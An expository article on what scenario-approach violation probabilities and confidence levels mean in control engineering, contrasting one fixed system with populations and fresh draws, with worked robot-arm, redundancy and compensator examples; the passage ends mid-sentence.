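# What scenario violation probabilities mean for one fixed but unknown system

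## What a scenario certificate states

The scenario approach is a method from control engineering for checking or choosing a design when some quantities that affect it are uncertain. A controller is the rule, usually a program, that turns a machine's sensor readings into commands for its motors or valves. How well it works depends on things the engineer does not fully know, such as the weight of a load, the stiffness of a joint or the strength of the wind. The engineer draws a finite number of combinations of these at random, tests or designs the controller on them, and uses a theorem to bound how often it would fail on further random draws, rather than proving that it copes with every combination. Tempo, Bai and Dabbene (1997), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis*, derived early explicit sample sizes for checking a given control system this way. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain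 convex programs*, extended the idea to design, where an optimizer picks the controller using the sampled cases.

A requirement that must hold for every value in a continuous range amounts to infinitely many constraints. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009) point out in *The scenario approach for systems and control design* that such problems are often intractable even when each single constraint is easy to handle. Engineers therefore turn to sampling, which relaxes the requirement so that it must hold for all but a small fraction of cases. Measuring that fraction requires a probability distribution over the cases, which somebody has to supply.

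### The quantities in the certificate

A *scenario*, written $\delta$, is one sampled instance of the uncertain quantity. It may be a value for a parameter of the plant (the control engineer's word for the machine or process under control), a sequence of disturbances such as gusts of wind, or both together. The *sampling distribution* $P$ is the probability distribution from which the scenarios come. Write $x$ for the design, that is, the list of numbers that fix the controller. The *violation probability* of $x$ is then

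$$V(x) = P\{\delta : x \text{ breaks its requirement on } \delta\}.$$

For a given controller and a given $P$, the violation probability is a single number, though usually nobody can compute it exactly. *The scenario approach* (Campi, Carè and Garatti, 2021) calls it the risk of the design.

The certificate also includes two numbers that the engineer chooses. The *violation level* $\epsilon$ is the largest violation probability the engineer will accept. The *confidence parameter* $\beta$ is an upper bound on the probability that the sampling procedure yields a design whose violation probability exceeds $\epsilon$. A *certificate* is the statement that $V(x) \le \epsilon$ with confidence at least $1-\beta$.

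The certificate contains two probabilities. $V(x)$ is a probability over one new scenario, with the controller held fixed, while $\beta$ is a probability over the whole sample of $N$ scenarios on which the engineer bases the certificate. A sample can be unlucky. In the extreme case, all $N$ draws are the same scenario, and the engineer learns almost nothing about the others from good behaviour on that one. If many engineers each repeated the procedure with their own $N$ draws, at most about a fraction $\beta$ of them would certify a controller with $V$ above $\epsilon$. This bound describes the procedure before anyone has drawn a sample, and it takes further argument to say what it implies about the one sample an engineer has.

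### Testing a controller that already exists

The simplest certificate concerns a controller that an engineer chose before drawing any scenarios. The engineer then draws $N$ independent scenarios from $P$, simulates the controller on each, and issues the certificate only if the controller meets its requirement on all of them.

The controller passes one random scenario with probability $1-V$, so it passes $N$ independent ones with probability $(1-V)^N$. If $V$ is larger than $\epsilon$, this is smaller than $(1-\epsilon)^N$. It is therefore enough to choose $N$ so that

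$$(1-\epsilon)^N \le \beta.$$

A controller whose violation probability exceeds $\epsilon$ then passes the test with probability at most $\beta$. For $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta = 10^{-6}$, dividing $\ln 10^{-6}$ by $\ln 0.99$ gives 1,374.6, so the test needs 1,375 scenarios.

The number of scenarios required is much more sensitive to $\epsilon$ than to $\beta$. Halving $\epsilon$ roughly doubles it, while making $\beta$ ten times smaller adds only about 229 scenarios at $\epsilon = 0.01$. Doubling the sample is therefore enough to reduce $\beta$ from one in a million to one in a trillion. The number doesn't depend on the plant, since each scenario contributes only a pass or a fail. The same 1,375 scenarios are enough for a machine with one uncertain parameter or a thousand, and for linear or highly nonlinear dynamics.

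A controller can pass the test even if it fails on some scenarios. For example, a controller that fails on one scenario in a thousand has a probability of $0.999^{1375}$, or about 25 percent, of passing all 1,375. The certificate it then receives is correct, because 0.001 is below 0.01, but the test has not located the *failure set* (the parameter values for which the controller breaks its requirement).

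### Designing a controller on the scenarios

In scenario optimization the engineer does not bring a finished controller. The engineer draws $N$ independent scenarios $\delta^{(1)}, \ldots, \delta^{(N)}$ and lets an optimizer look for the cheapest design that satisfies the requirement on every one of them:

$$\min_{x} \; c^{\top}x \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x,\delta^{(i)}) \le 0, \quad i = 1,\ldots,N.$$

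Here $x$ is a list of $d$ decision variables, $c^{\top}x$ is the objective to be minimized, and $f(x,\delta) \le 0$ means that design $x$ meets its requirement on scenario $\delta$. The classical theory assumes that $f$ is convex in $x$ for each $\delta$. Roughly, this means that if two designs satisfy a constraint, so does every mixture of the two, and this property lets standard solvers find the optimum reliably. $f$ can depend on $\delta$ in an arbitrarily irregular way.

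In an example from the 2009 tutorial by Campi and colleagues, measurable noise disturbs the output of a plant whose four coefficients are "not precisely known". The engineer wants a compensator that keeps the variance of the output small, and must choose its two gains. The optimizer minimizes an upper bound $h$ on the variance that holds for every sampled set of coefficients. The three decision variables are the two gains and $h$. With 5,206 scenarios, the solver returned $h = 1.16$. The conclusion, at $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta = 10^{-10}$, is that the compensator keeps the variance at or below 1.16 for all plants in the uncertainty set (the set of parameter values regarded as possible) except a fraction of at most 1 percent.

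What justifies the number of scenarios is a theorem that Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved. Let $x^*_N$ be the solution of the scenario program. Assuming that a solution exists and is unique, conditions that they also show how to relax,

$$P^N\{V(x^*_N) > \epsilon\} \;\le\; \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \binom{N}{k}(1-\epsilon)^{N-k}\,\epsilon^{k}.$$

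The symbol $P^N$ is the probability over the whole sample. The right-hand side is the chance of getting fewer than $d$ heads in $N$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $\epsilon$. To obtain a certificate, the engineer increases $N$ until this chance is at most $\beta$. No better bound of this general form is possible, because the two sides are equal for one class of problems.

Solving for $N$ takes a computer, so practitioners often use a simpler condition that is sufficient but somewhat wasteful:

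$$N \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + d\right).$$

This is where the 5,206 comes from, with $d = 3$.

When $d = 1$, the binomial sum has a single term, $(1-\epsilon)^N$, and the condition is the same as for the test in the previous section. Each additional decision variable adds a term and increases the required $N$. The table shows this effect for $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta = 10^{-5}$. The figures for the binomial bound come from Campi and Garatti, and the others follow from the formulas.

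| Task | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Test of a fixed controller | 1,146 |
| Design with 3 decision variables, binomial bound | 1,650 |
| Design with 10 decision variables, binomial bound | 2,942 |
| Design with 10 decision variables, simpler condition | 4,303 |

### Why a designed controller needs more scenarios

In the test, a run of $N$ passes is evidence that the controller is good, because a bad one would probably have failed at least once. In the design problem, the optimizer enforces the requirement on all $N$ scenarios, so the solution passes them whatever its quality. For example, a design with $d = 10$ decision variables, optimized on $N = 10$ scenarios, passes all ten. But in the class of problems where the bound is exact, the average violation probability of a design is $d/(N+1)$, which here is 10/11, so such a design fails on average on about nine out of ten new scenarios.

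A scenario is a *support constraint* if removing it would change the solution. A convex program with $d$ decision variables has at most $d$ support constraints. The certificate's bound is exact when there are always exactly $d$. If the engineer knew in advance which $d$ scenarios would determine the design, the other $N-d$ would be a fresh test of a fixed controller, and a design with violation probability $\alpha$ would pass it with probability $(1-\alpha)^{N-d}$. For a design with $\alpha > \epsilon$, this is less than $(1-\epsilon)^{N-d}$. But nobody knows in advance which $d$ scenarios will matter, and there are $\binom{N}{d}$ ways to choose them. Adding up over all these choices gives the cruder bound $\binom{N}{d}(1-\epsilon)^{N-d}$, which researchers used before 2008.

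That bound can be useless. For $d = 3$, $N = 1{,}650$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$ it comes to 48.4, as an upper limit on a probability. Campi and Garatti got from there to about $10^{-5}$ for the same numbers by also working out how good a design on $d$ scenarios alone is likely to be. In the exact class its violation probability is at most $\alpha$ with probability $\alpha^d$, so good designs are rare at that stage, and weighting the survival chance accordingly gives

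$$P^N\{V(x^*_N) > \epsilon\} = \binom{N}{d}\int_{\epsilon}^{1}(1-\alpha)^{N-d}\, d\,\alpha^{d-1}\,\mathrm{d}\alpha,$$

where the $d$ in front of $\alpha^{d-1}$ is the number of decision variables. This integral equals the binomial sum.

An engineer who can run more simulations can finish the design and then test it on scenarios that played no part in it. The controller is fixed with respect to the new sample, so 1,375 passes suffice regardless of the number of decision variables. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (Calafiore, 2016) alternates design and test steps until a design passes, which lets the engineer use fewer design scenarios in exchange for more expected repetitions. If an engineer instead produces $M$ designs, each with its own certificate at level $\beta$, and chooses among them after seeing the results, the union bound gives a confidence of only $1 - M\beta$. This is seldom a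 serious obstacle, because making $\beta$ much smaller requires relatively few extra scenarios.

Newer results do not require convexity. In their 2021 review, Campi and colleagues describe bounds that depend on the *complexity* of the solution instead of the number of decision variables. Complexity is the size of the smallest subset of the scenarios that would have led to the same design. The engineer counts it after the optimization and uses it to find the corresponding $\epsilon$. In *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026) reuse the same scenarios to certify properties that the design did not target. For instance, one can design a controller to stabilize a plant and then bound the probability that it lacks a specified stability margin. In all these results, the certificate is still a bound on a probability under $P$,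 with confidence taken over samples from $P$.

### A bound for every sampling distribution

Neither the test nor the binomial bound requires the engineer to know $P$. Campi and colleagues illustrate this in their 2021 review with a simulation in which the task was to predict the severity of a disease from a simple measurement, using a band of constant width around a straight line, with three decision variables. They drew 100 artificial patients, fitted the narrowest band that contained them all, computed the band's true violation probability, and repeated this 1,000 times. The violation probability never exceeded 0.11, which is consistent with the theoretical chance of 0.00077 per repetition of exceeding it. They then replaced the distribution of patients with a quite different one. The fitted bands were much narrower, but the distribution of the violation probability was exactly the same.

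In this problem the agreement is exact because three scenarios always determine the band. In general the distribution of $V$ varies with $P$, and only the upper bound holds in every case. The bound also requires the scenarios to be independent draws from the same $P$. Campi and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is limiting for field data. Weather on successive days, for example, is not independent.

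The theorem is valid for every $P$, but the choice of $P$ still matters a great deal because $V$ is defined by $P$. The same controller can have a violation probability of 0.001 under one distribution and 0.3 under another, and both certificates can be correct. The theorem connects the sample to the distribution it came from, but it doesn't establish whether that distribution describes anything outside the computer. The founding papers deliberately left that question open. Calafiore and Campi bounded the "measure (probability or volume)" of the violated constraints. Campi and Garatti noted that $P$ is sometimes the actual probability with which the uncertain parameter takes its values and sometimes only describes the relative importance attached to different instances.

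With field data, $P$ is the real process that produced the observations, and the engineer has to argue that they are independent. With scenarios from a random number generator, independence is nearly automatic, but $P$ is a formula the engineer chose. The theorem's assumptions are therefore easiest to satisfy when there is the least reason to think that $P$ describes the world.

### One robot with one friction coefficient

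Engineers distinguish *aleatory uncertainty*, which is variation in outcomes across repetitions that a frequency can describe, from *epistemic uncertainty*, which is lack of knowledge about something that has a definite value. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with the wind load on a building. The load varies from storm to storm however much data the engineer collects, so this uncertainty is aleatory. Uncertainty about the load's long-term average is epistemic, because the engineer estimates that average from a limited historical record and more years of data would narrow the estimate. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) draws the line pragmatically, by whether the modeller sees a possibility of reducing the uncertainty with more data or better models. Li and colleagues complain that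 engineers still routinely mix the two in their calculations.

A scenario can contain epistemic or aleatory uncertainty. In the compensator example, if there is one plant, the uncertainty in the four coefficients is epistemic, because each coefficient has one value that nobody has measured precisely. The noise acting on that plant is aleatory.

A robot arm has a single joint with friction coefficient $\theta$. This particular arm has one true coefficient, $\theta^*$, which we treat as constant. The engineer does not know it but is sure that it lies between 0.1 and 0.5. To test a controller, the engineer draws 1,375 values of $\theta$ from that range, for example uniformly, and simulates the arm with each. The controller passes every time. The resulting certificate bounds the violation probability by 0.01, with $\beta = 10^{-6}$.

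Now suppose that the controller fails whenever $\theta$ is above 0.4996. Uniform draws land there once in a thousand times, so the certificate is correct. If we ignore for now any disturbance $w$ that changes from run to run, the arm meets its requirement on every run if $\theta^*$ is 0.3 and fails on every run if $\theta^*$ is 0.4998. The arm does not fail on 1 percent of its runs, or on one run in a thousand, in either case. The engineer's computer draws give no information about which case is the actual one. The engineer therefore has to decide how much assurance a true statement about a distribution provides about a robot with a single $\theta^*$.

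## One fixed system compared with a population of systems

The violation probability has a direct physical meaning when a design meets a new, independent scenario each time someone uses it. Garatti and Campi (2023), in *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization*, derive this meaning from the law of large numbers, the theorem that the average over many independent repetitions settles on its expected value. Suppose that an engineer has fixed the design $x$ with the help of $N$ scenarios and that further scenarios keep arriving from $P$. Count 1 for each new scenario on which $x$ breaks its requirement and 0 for each of the others. Then, with probability one,

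$$\lim_{M\to\infty}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\{x \text{ breaks its requirement on } \delta^{(N+j)}\} = V(x).$$

The count starts at scenario $N+1$ because the design depends on the first $N$. On this reading, $V(x)$ is the share of failures over a long period of use. Garatti and Campi mention a digital filter that processes many signals and an investment held for many days. Over years of use, a filter with $V = 0.01$ will fail on about one signal in a hundred.

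Most of the examples in the 2021 review by Campi and colleagues have this structure. An audio filter in a phone meets many transmission channels over the life of the device, a prediction about a therapy applies to one patient after another, and a heating controller operates under changing weather and with people whose habits differ from hour to hour. Another example in the review is a controller for a linear plant with uncertain poles (the numbers that determine how quickly the plant responds and whether it is stable). Patients and weather change while the design is in use, but a plant's poles stay the same apart from wear, so they vary only if somebody installs the same controller on many plants. This difference is easy to miss because the review uses $\delta$ for the poles as well as for the patients and the weather.

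For one plant with parameter $\theta^*$ and no disturbance, every future scenario is the same, $\delta^{(N+j)} = \theta^*$ for all $j$, so the average on the left-hand side is 0 or 1, as it was for the arm with one friction coefficient. The law of large numbers doesn't apply here because it assumes independent draws from $P$. The long-run share would be 0.01 only if someone replaced the plant with a new one drawn from $P$ before every run.

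A manufacturing process may have drawn $\theta^*$ once, in the sense that joints leave the factory with varying friction and this one came out at 0.3. For a one-off machine, there was no draw. The distinction affects where a figure such as 0.01 could come from, but not what happens afterwards, since every run uses the same value in both cases.

### A hundred runs at one percent

Suppose a robot arm lifts parcels, and its controller has a violation probability of 0.01. In the first case, the uncertain quantity is the shape of the parcel, which changes at random before every run. Over 100 runs, the probability of no failure is $0.99^{100}$, or 36.6 percent, so the probability of at least one failure is 63.4 percent.

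Suppose instead that the parcels are identical and the uncertain quantity is the friction in this one arm. The engineer has a credence (a degree of belief expressed as a probability) of 1 percent that $\theta^*$ lies in the failure set. The probability of at least one failure in 100 runs is then only 1 percent, but if the arm fails once, it fails all 100 times. The expected number of failures is one in both cases, since the changing parcels give $100 \times 0.01$ and the fixed arm has a 1 percent chance of 100 failures.

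| Over 100 runs | Fresh draw each run | One fixed system |
|---|---|---|
| At least one failure | 63.4% | 1% |
| Ten or more failures | less than 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| All runs fail | $10^{-200}$ | 1% |
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the number of failures | 0.995 | 9.95 |

Which situation is worse depends on the losses. If every dropped parcel costs the same and the owner cares only about the average total cost, the two situations are equally bad. If the first failure wrecks the arm, the owner is far better off with the fixed uncertainty, and reading 0.01 as a risk that recurs on every run would exaggerate the danger. If the business can absorb a few dropped parcels but not ten, the fixed uncertainty is much more dangerous.

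The owner can also stop operation for good at the first failure, which reduces the expected number of failures from 1 to 0.634 with fresh draws, and from 1 to 0.01 with the fixed arm.

An engineer also learns much more from a single clean run when the system is fixed than when it varies. When the parcels vary and the engineer already knows that $V = 0.01$, a clean run leaves the probability of failure on the next run at 1 percent. If $V$ is unknown, each clean run provides a little evidence about it, and by the formula for testing a fixed controller, it takes 299 of them to certify $V \le 0.01$ with 95 percent confidence. With the fixed arm, one clean run reduces the credence in failure from 1 percent to zero, because an arm in the failure set would have failed. In the earlier example, where the controller fails when friction exceeds 0.4996, one clean run on the real arm shows that $\theta^*$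 is no higher than that, which all 1,375 simulated passes together couldn't show.

This relies on nothing else varying between runs, and on the run revealing whether the arm meets the requirement. An ordinary run doesn't reveal a stability margin, for example, and sometimes the first failure would be too serious to risk. Many real systems combine both kinds of uncertainty. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a levee. Uncertainty about the highest future water level is aleatory, while uncertainty about the level the levee can withstand is epistemic. If the levee holds in one flood, an engineer learns something about its strength, which still applies later if the levee hasn't deteriorated, but almost nothing about how high the next flood will be.

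### Shared faults and redundancy

Engineers often install two units so that one can take over when the other fails. If each unit has a 1 percent probability of failing and the failures are independent, both fail with probability $0.01 \times 0.01 = 10^{-4}$. If the units are of the same type and the 1 percent is credence in a design fault that would make both fail, both fail with probability $10^{-2}$, so the back-up gives no protection against that fault. A third unit would reduce the probability that all fail to $10^{-6}$ if failures are independent, but it would stay at $10^{-2}$ for the shared fault. An engineer who sees one unit work also learns that the other works if the fault would be shared, but learns nothing about the other if failures are independent.

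Intermediate cases follow from a short calculation. Let $q(\theta)$ be the probability that a unit with parameter $\theta$ fails on a given run, and suppose that two units have the same $\theta$ but otherwise fail independently. Averaging over the engineer's credence about $\theta$ gives

$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[q(\theta)^2] = \big(\mathbb{E}[q(\theta)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(q(\theta)\big).$$

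The square of the average is the figure for independent units, and the variance is added because the common parameter is unknown. For the design fault, $q$ is 0 or 1, the variance is 0.0099, and the total is 0.01. Suppose instead that the engineer is 90 percent sure that the units never fail and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a weakness that makes each of them fail on one run in ten. The average is still 0.01, but the probability that both fail on the same run is 0.001, ten times the independent figure. Clean runs are now only moderately informative. One clean run lowers credence in the weakness from 10 percent to 9.1 percent, and 100 lower it to about three in a million.

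Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen consider this a central reason to care what kind of uncertainty one has. Epistemic uncertainty can make events dependent, and an analyst who treats it as run-to-run randomness may miss the dependence. They demonstrate this with two simple examples, one on systems of components and one on reliability over time, which have the same form as the redundant pair and the hundred runs. The wind load on a building, which Li and colleagues discuss, is another instance. If an engineer underestimates the long-term average from a short record, the estimate is too low for every storm and for every building designed with it.

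Assuming independence can either understate or overstate the risk of failure. In the example above, it makes a redundant system look a hundred times less likely to fail than it is. For a system that needs both units to work, it gives a failure probability of 1.99 percent, while a shared fault gives 1 percent.

### Probabilities for a single case

The 1 percent for the fixed arm is a credence, and someone who accepts only frequencies as probabilities would not count it as one. Richard von Mises, who developed the frequency theory of probability in the early twentieth century, defined probability only for a *collective*, a long series of comparable events in which the relative frequency of an outcome approaches a stable value. On his theory, an insurer can state the probability of dying within a year for a large class of people, but the phrase has no meaning when applied to one particular person.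 Philosophers call this the *problem of the single case*.

At Åknes in Norway, a rock slide of up to 100 million cubic metres threatens the tourist site of Geiranger. *On probability in risk analysis of natural disasters* uses this slope to criticize the common practice of interpreting the probability of rare disasters as a frequency when there are few data. An analyst who still wants a frequency has to decide which other slopes to count.

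That decision leads to the *reference class problem*, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach discussed in 1949. Every individual belongs to many classes. Our controller might fail on 1 percent of all arms of a certain model, 5 percent of those with bearings from one supplier, and 0.1 percent of those serviced last month. If this arm has that supplier's bearings and was serviced last month, it belongs to all three classes, and none of the three rates is obviously the right one for it. Narrowing the class further doesn't settle which rate to use, because the narrowest class contains only this arm, and there the frequency is again 0 or 1.

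An analyst could stop dividing a class once no further division would change the frequency. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) points out that nobody can verify this condition with finite data and computation, because it covers every possible way of dividing the data. According to the paper, statistical methods can reduce the problem when an analyst makes many predictions at once, but they cannot solve it for an individual.

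Calling the number a credence does not help much either. According to *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023), the main difficulty is deciding which objective considerations should constrain a credence, and an engineer with the figures of 1, 5 and 0.1 percent still has to make that decision. The paper draws on the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects the rival interpretations of probability as well as the frequency theory. Hájek's response was to treat conditional probability as basic, so that a probability always belongs to an event *given* some description.

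A violation probability is always relative to a sampling distribution, which serves as the reference class. When the scenarios come from a random number generator, the class consists of simulated arms.

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) define terms that let an analyst use frequencies and credences together. They think frequentists and subjectivists are both right but are talking about different things. They reserve "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, including imagined ones, and "probability" for a degree of confidence. They use a lottery to put numbers on confidence. If a basket contains coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000, a probability of 0.632 means the confidence you would have that a blind draw produces a coupon numbered 632 or less. People who share this scale can apply it to events that happen only once.

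The two ideas combine in what Kaplan and Garrick call "probability of frequency". Asked for the probability of heads on the next toss of a coin, a person can answer with one number. Asked what share of the next 10,000 tosses will be heads, the same person doesn't know, and can best answer with a curve $p(\phi)$ that spreads confidence over the possible frequencies $\phi$. The single number follows from the curve:

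$$\Pr(\text{heads on the next toss}) = \int_0^1 \phi\, p(\phi)\, \mathrm{d}\phi.$$

The number alone does not determine the curve, which is the difficulty with the hundred runs. When the parcels change and $V$ is known, all the probability is at a frequency of 0.01. For the fixed arm, 99 percent of the probability is at a frequency of 0 and 1 percent is at a frequency of 1. Both curves give 0.01 for the next run, so an engineer who reports only that figure does not show which curve applies.

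Kaplan and Garrick define the frequency of turbine trips (shutdowns of the turbine) at a specific nuclear power plant by imagining that the plant operates for millions of years. Other plants have different frequencies, and the analyst can describe this spread with a "population variability curve" based on their records. The analyst uses the curve as the starting credence for the specific plant, then updates it with that plant's own history. However, choosing a starting credence raises problems of its own.

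When a computer generates the scenarios, neither of the two probabilities in a scenario certificate, $V$ and $\beta$, is a degree of confidence about how often the real arm fails.

Straub and colleagues argue that one can justify using probability for both aleatory and epistemic uncertainty by accepting it as a degree of belief or simply as a pragmatic choice. They therefore see no need for the other tools that some researchers would use instead for epistemic uncertainty. They still separate the two kinds in the calculation, averaging over the aleatory quantities for each fixed value of the epistemic ones. Control engineers can do something similar in a design problem by placing one probability constraint inside another.

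### Cases between one system and many

Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty can be hard to tell apart, although standard definitions make it sound easy. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, call aleatory uncertainty objective and epistemic uncertainty subjective, whereas Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen leave the label to the modeller. Analysts at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States had this difficulty with a nuclear safety model whose inputs were almost all deterministic. They set out to check whether relabelling the uncertainties would change a study's conclusions. It is often easier to ask which runs or machines share the same value of the uncertain quantity than to classify the uncertainty.

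Suppose friction varies among the robot arms from a production line, and the controller fails on 1 percent of them. A manufacturer who ships 10,000 arms can expect about 100 bad ones, with a standard deviation of about ten if the faults are independent. The 99 percent that work are the reliability in the sense of *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2*, which is the proportion of systems that meet the requirement when many go into service. The book adds that this reading may require input distributions that contain only aleatory uncertainty. The scenarios behind the certificate would then have to reflect the actual spread of friction on the line. A uniform distribution between 0.1 and 0.5, which the engineer chose because there was no better information, would not give the share of bad arms.

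The probability of at least one failure is 63.4 percent if 100 customers each run their own arm once, but 1 percent if one customer runs one arm 100 times. Chabridon (2020) quotes a definition in lecture slides that counts both fluctuations in time and differences among components as variability. The differences among arms do behave like repeated random draws for the manufacturer, but the friction of a customer's own arm is an unknown constant. The 1 percent figure is reasonable while the customer knows only the arm's origin, but a measurement of its friction would replace that figure.

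A parameter that changes through slow wear is neither constant nor drawn afresh for each run. Suppose that friction in a joint rises evenly from 0.1 to 0.5 over 10,000 runs, after which a technician fits a new joint and the cycle starts again. The controller fails when friction exceeds 0.4996, which happens in the last ten runs of each cycle, so the long-run share of failures is one in a thousand. The uniform distribution has a physical meaning here, because it describes how much of its working life the joint spends at each level of friction. It is therefore correct to read $V$ as the long-run share of failures, even though successive runs are far from independent.

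Calculations that assume fresh draws still give wrong answers. If runs were independent with $V = 0.001$, a stretch of 100 runs would contain a failure with probability 9.5 percent. Here, failures come in blocks of ten, so a stretch of 100 runs that begins at a random point in the cycle contains one with probability 1.1 percent. Past runs help predict the near future but are a poor guide to the distant future. A joint that has just completed 9,990 clean runs will fail on each of the next ten.

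The same problem arises when a company copies a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights set by training, into a fleet of robots. Suppose 1,000 robots run the same weights, and the company has a credence of 1 percent that the weights contain a flaw that makes every robot fail at a certain task. Then there is a 1 percent probability that all 1,000 fail and a 99 percent probability that none does. If each robot instead had its own independent 1 percent chance of a hardware fault, the expected number of bad robots would still be ten, but the probability of having none would be only about 4 in 100,000.

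The robots still work in different places and encounter different situations, so their logs contain many samples of situations but information about only one network. If a flaw shows up only in rare situations that the robots encounter separately, failures will be scattered across the fleet, and the violation probability over those situations is the actual long-run share in which that network fails. If something triggers the flaw in all the robots at once, such as a faulty map update, they can all fail on the same day.

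What is learned from testing one copy of the network applies to every copy in the fleet, as a fault in the weights does. If the computation is deterministic, any input that one copy handles correctly will be handled correctly by the others, whereas a good run on one arm from the production line is little evidence of the friction in the next. A second copy of the network is also no back-up against a flaw in the weights, because it produces the same wrong command from the same input.

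## Sampling a parameter that is not random

Engineers can draw thousands of random values for an arm's friction coefficient, even though the arm has only one. They do this because a distribution over the possible values makes some calculations feasible, and the practice is older than the scenario approach. Classical robust control, the part of the field that deals with uncertain plants, uses no distribution. It treats an unknown parameter as a fixed number between known bounds and requires a controller to work for every value between them. But a controller that must handle all combinations of parameters, even the unusual ones, often performs worse, and checking them all can take far too long.

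### The probability of instability

Stengel and Ryan (1989) proposed a simple alternative in *Stochastic Robustness of Linear Control Systems*. A linear control system is unstable if any of its eigenvalues has a positive real part. A computer can calculate these eigenvalues from the equations of the plant and the controller. The engineer chooses a distribution for the uncertain parameters, draws values from it many times and calculates the eigenvalues each time. The share of draws that give an unstable system is an estimate of the *probability of instability*, a concept that Stengel and Ryan trace to earlier work on the flight control system of the Space Shuttle.

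They allowed any distribution. They argued that real parameters usually have bounds, partly because quality control removes out-of-tolerance components before they leave the factory. They singled out the uniform distribution because it suits bounded quantities and because most random number generators produce it by default. The point about random number generators concerns only software, not the components themselves.

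In one of Stengel and Ryan's examples, a feedback controller stabilizes an unstable plant. The uncertain parameter $\mu$ is the actual effect of the control signal divided by the effect the designer assumed, so its nominal value is 1. They compare a low-gain controller with a high-gain one, which reacts more strongly to the same measurement. By a standard stability test, the low-gain controller can stabilize the plant only if $\mu$ is between 0.875 and 1.0625, and the high-gain controller only if $\mu$ is between 0.9902 and 1.0001. They draw $\mu$ from several distributions based on these intervals.

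| Distribution of $\mu$ | Low gain | High gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, spread scaled to each controller's own interval | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Normal, low-gain controller's spread for both | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Uniform over each controller's own interval | 0.27 | 0.01 |

The high-gain controller looks safer when the spread of the sampled $\mu$ values matches that controller's interval, but this interval is about nineteen times narrower than the low-gain controller's. With the same spread for both, the high-gain controller is unstable on nearly every draw. A plant with $\mu = 0.95$ is stable with the low-gain controller and unstable with the high-gain one, whatever distribution the engineer samples from.

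Stengel and Ryan were less certain about how many draws an engineer needs. Ten parameters with ten levels each have ten billion combinations, and they calculated that 10,000 random draws correspond to fewer than three levels per parameter. This comparison is reasonable if the draws have to cover the whole range. If they only have to estimate a probability, the number of draws needed doesn't depend on the number of parameters, as in the test of a fixed controller. In their journal article, *Stochastic robustness of linear time-invariant control systems* (1991), they used confidence intervals to describe the precision of the estimate.

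Khargonekar and Tikku (1996), in *Randomized algorithms for robust control analysis and synthesis have polynomial complexity*, used sampling because most problems in robust control are NP-hard, which means roughly that every known method for solving all cases can take a computing time that explodes as the problem grows. They showed that the computation becomes manageable if an engineer accepts high confidence instead of a worst-case guarantee. Tempo, Bai and Dabbene published their explicit sample sizes a year later, and Calafiore and Campi then extended sampling from checking controllers to designing them. The distribution entered control engineering because it made these calculations possible, not because anyone had found new evidence that plant parameters vary.

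### Likelihood or relative importance

Advocates of the scenario approach acknowledged this early on. Campi and colleagues write in their 2009 tutorial, as Campi and Garatti did in 2008, that the distribution sometimes measures likelihood and sometimes "simply describes the relative importance we attribute to different uncertainty instances". Campi and Calafiore point out in *Decision making in an uncertain environment* that under a uniform density the violation probability measures the volume of the set where the design fails.

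On the importance reading, $P$ is a set of weights. An engineer might give extra weight to friction values between 0.2 and 0.4 because a failure there would do more damage, or might weight all values equally for lack of a reason not to. A violation probability of 0.01 then means that the controller fails on 1 percent of the total weight. The engineer may have good reasons for wanting this score to be low, but can't use it as an ordinary probability of failure. Raising 0.99 to the hundredth power doesn't give the chance of a hundred clean runs, and squaring 0.01 doesn't give the chance that two redundant units both fail. The confidence parameter $\beta$ is still an ordinary probability, because the computer draws the scenarios at random.

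Bai, Tempo and Fu (1998), in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, describe the probability of the failure set as its "weighted" volume and call this quantity meaningless unless the engineer has reasons for the chosen distribution. For the same controller and plant, the violation probability is 0 if the distribution puts no probability on the failure set and 1 if it puts all its probability there.

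They then looked for a distribution that would be a reasonable choice for everyone. One of their theorems shows that the distribution the engineer used to define volume is a worst-case distribution in a certain minimax sense. If volume has its ordinary meaning, this is the uniform distribution. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't help an engineer who is unsure how to measure volume.

In *Probability in Control*, Willems complains that users of probability models seldom discuss what the probabilities mean or where the numbers come from. The importance reading gives the probabilities a meaning, but an engineer who adopts it still has to explain where the weights come from. Choosing a uniform distribution by default does not explain them.

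### The compensator and the owner of one plant

The compensator example in the 2009 tutorial shows what this means in practice. The plant follows the equation

$$y_{t+1} = a\,y_t + b\,u_t + c_1 w_t + c_2 w_{t-1},$$

where $y_t$ is the output at time $t$, $u_t$ is the control signal and $w_t$ is noise that a sensor measures. The compensator sets $u_t = k_1 w_t + k_2 w_{t-1}$, and the long-run variance of the output is then

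$$\frac{(c_1+bk_1)^2+(c_2+bk_2)^2+2a(c_1+bk_1)(c_2+bk_2)}{1-a^2}.$$

An engineer who knew the four coefficients could choose $k_1 = -c_1/b$ and $k_2 = -c_2/b$, which would cancel the noise and make the variance zero.

Campi and colleagues describe the possible plants with two auxiliary variables, here called $s_1$ and $s_2$, each between $-1/3$ and $1/3$. All four coefficients are functions of these two. For instance,

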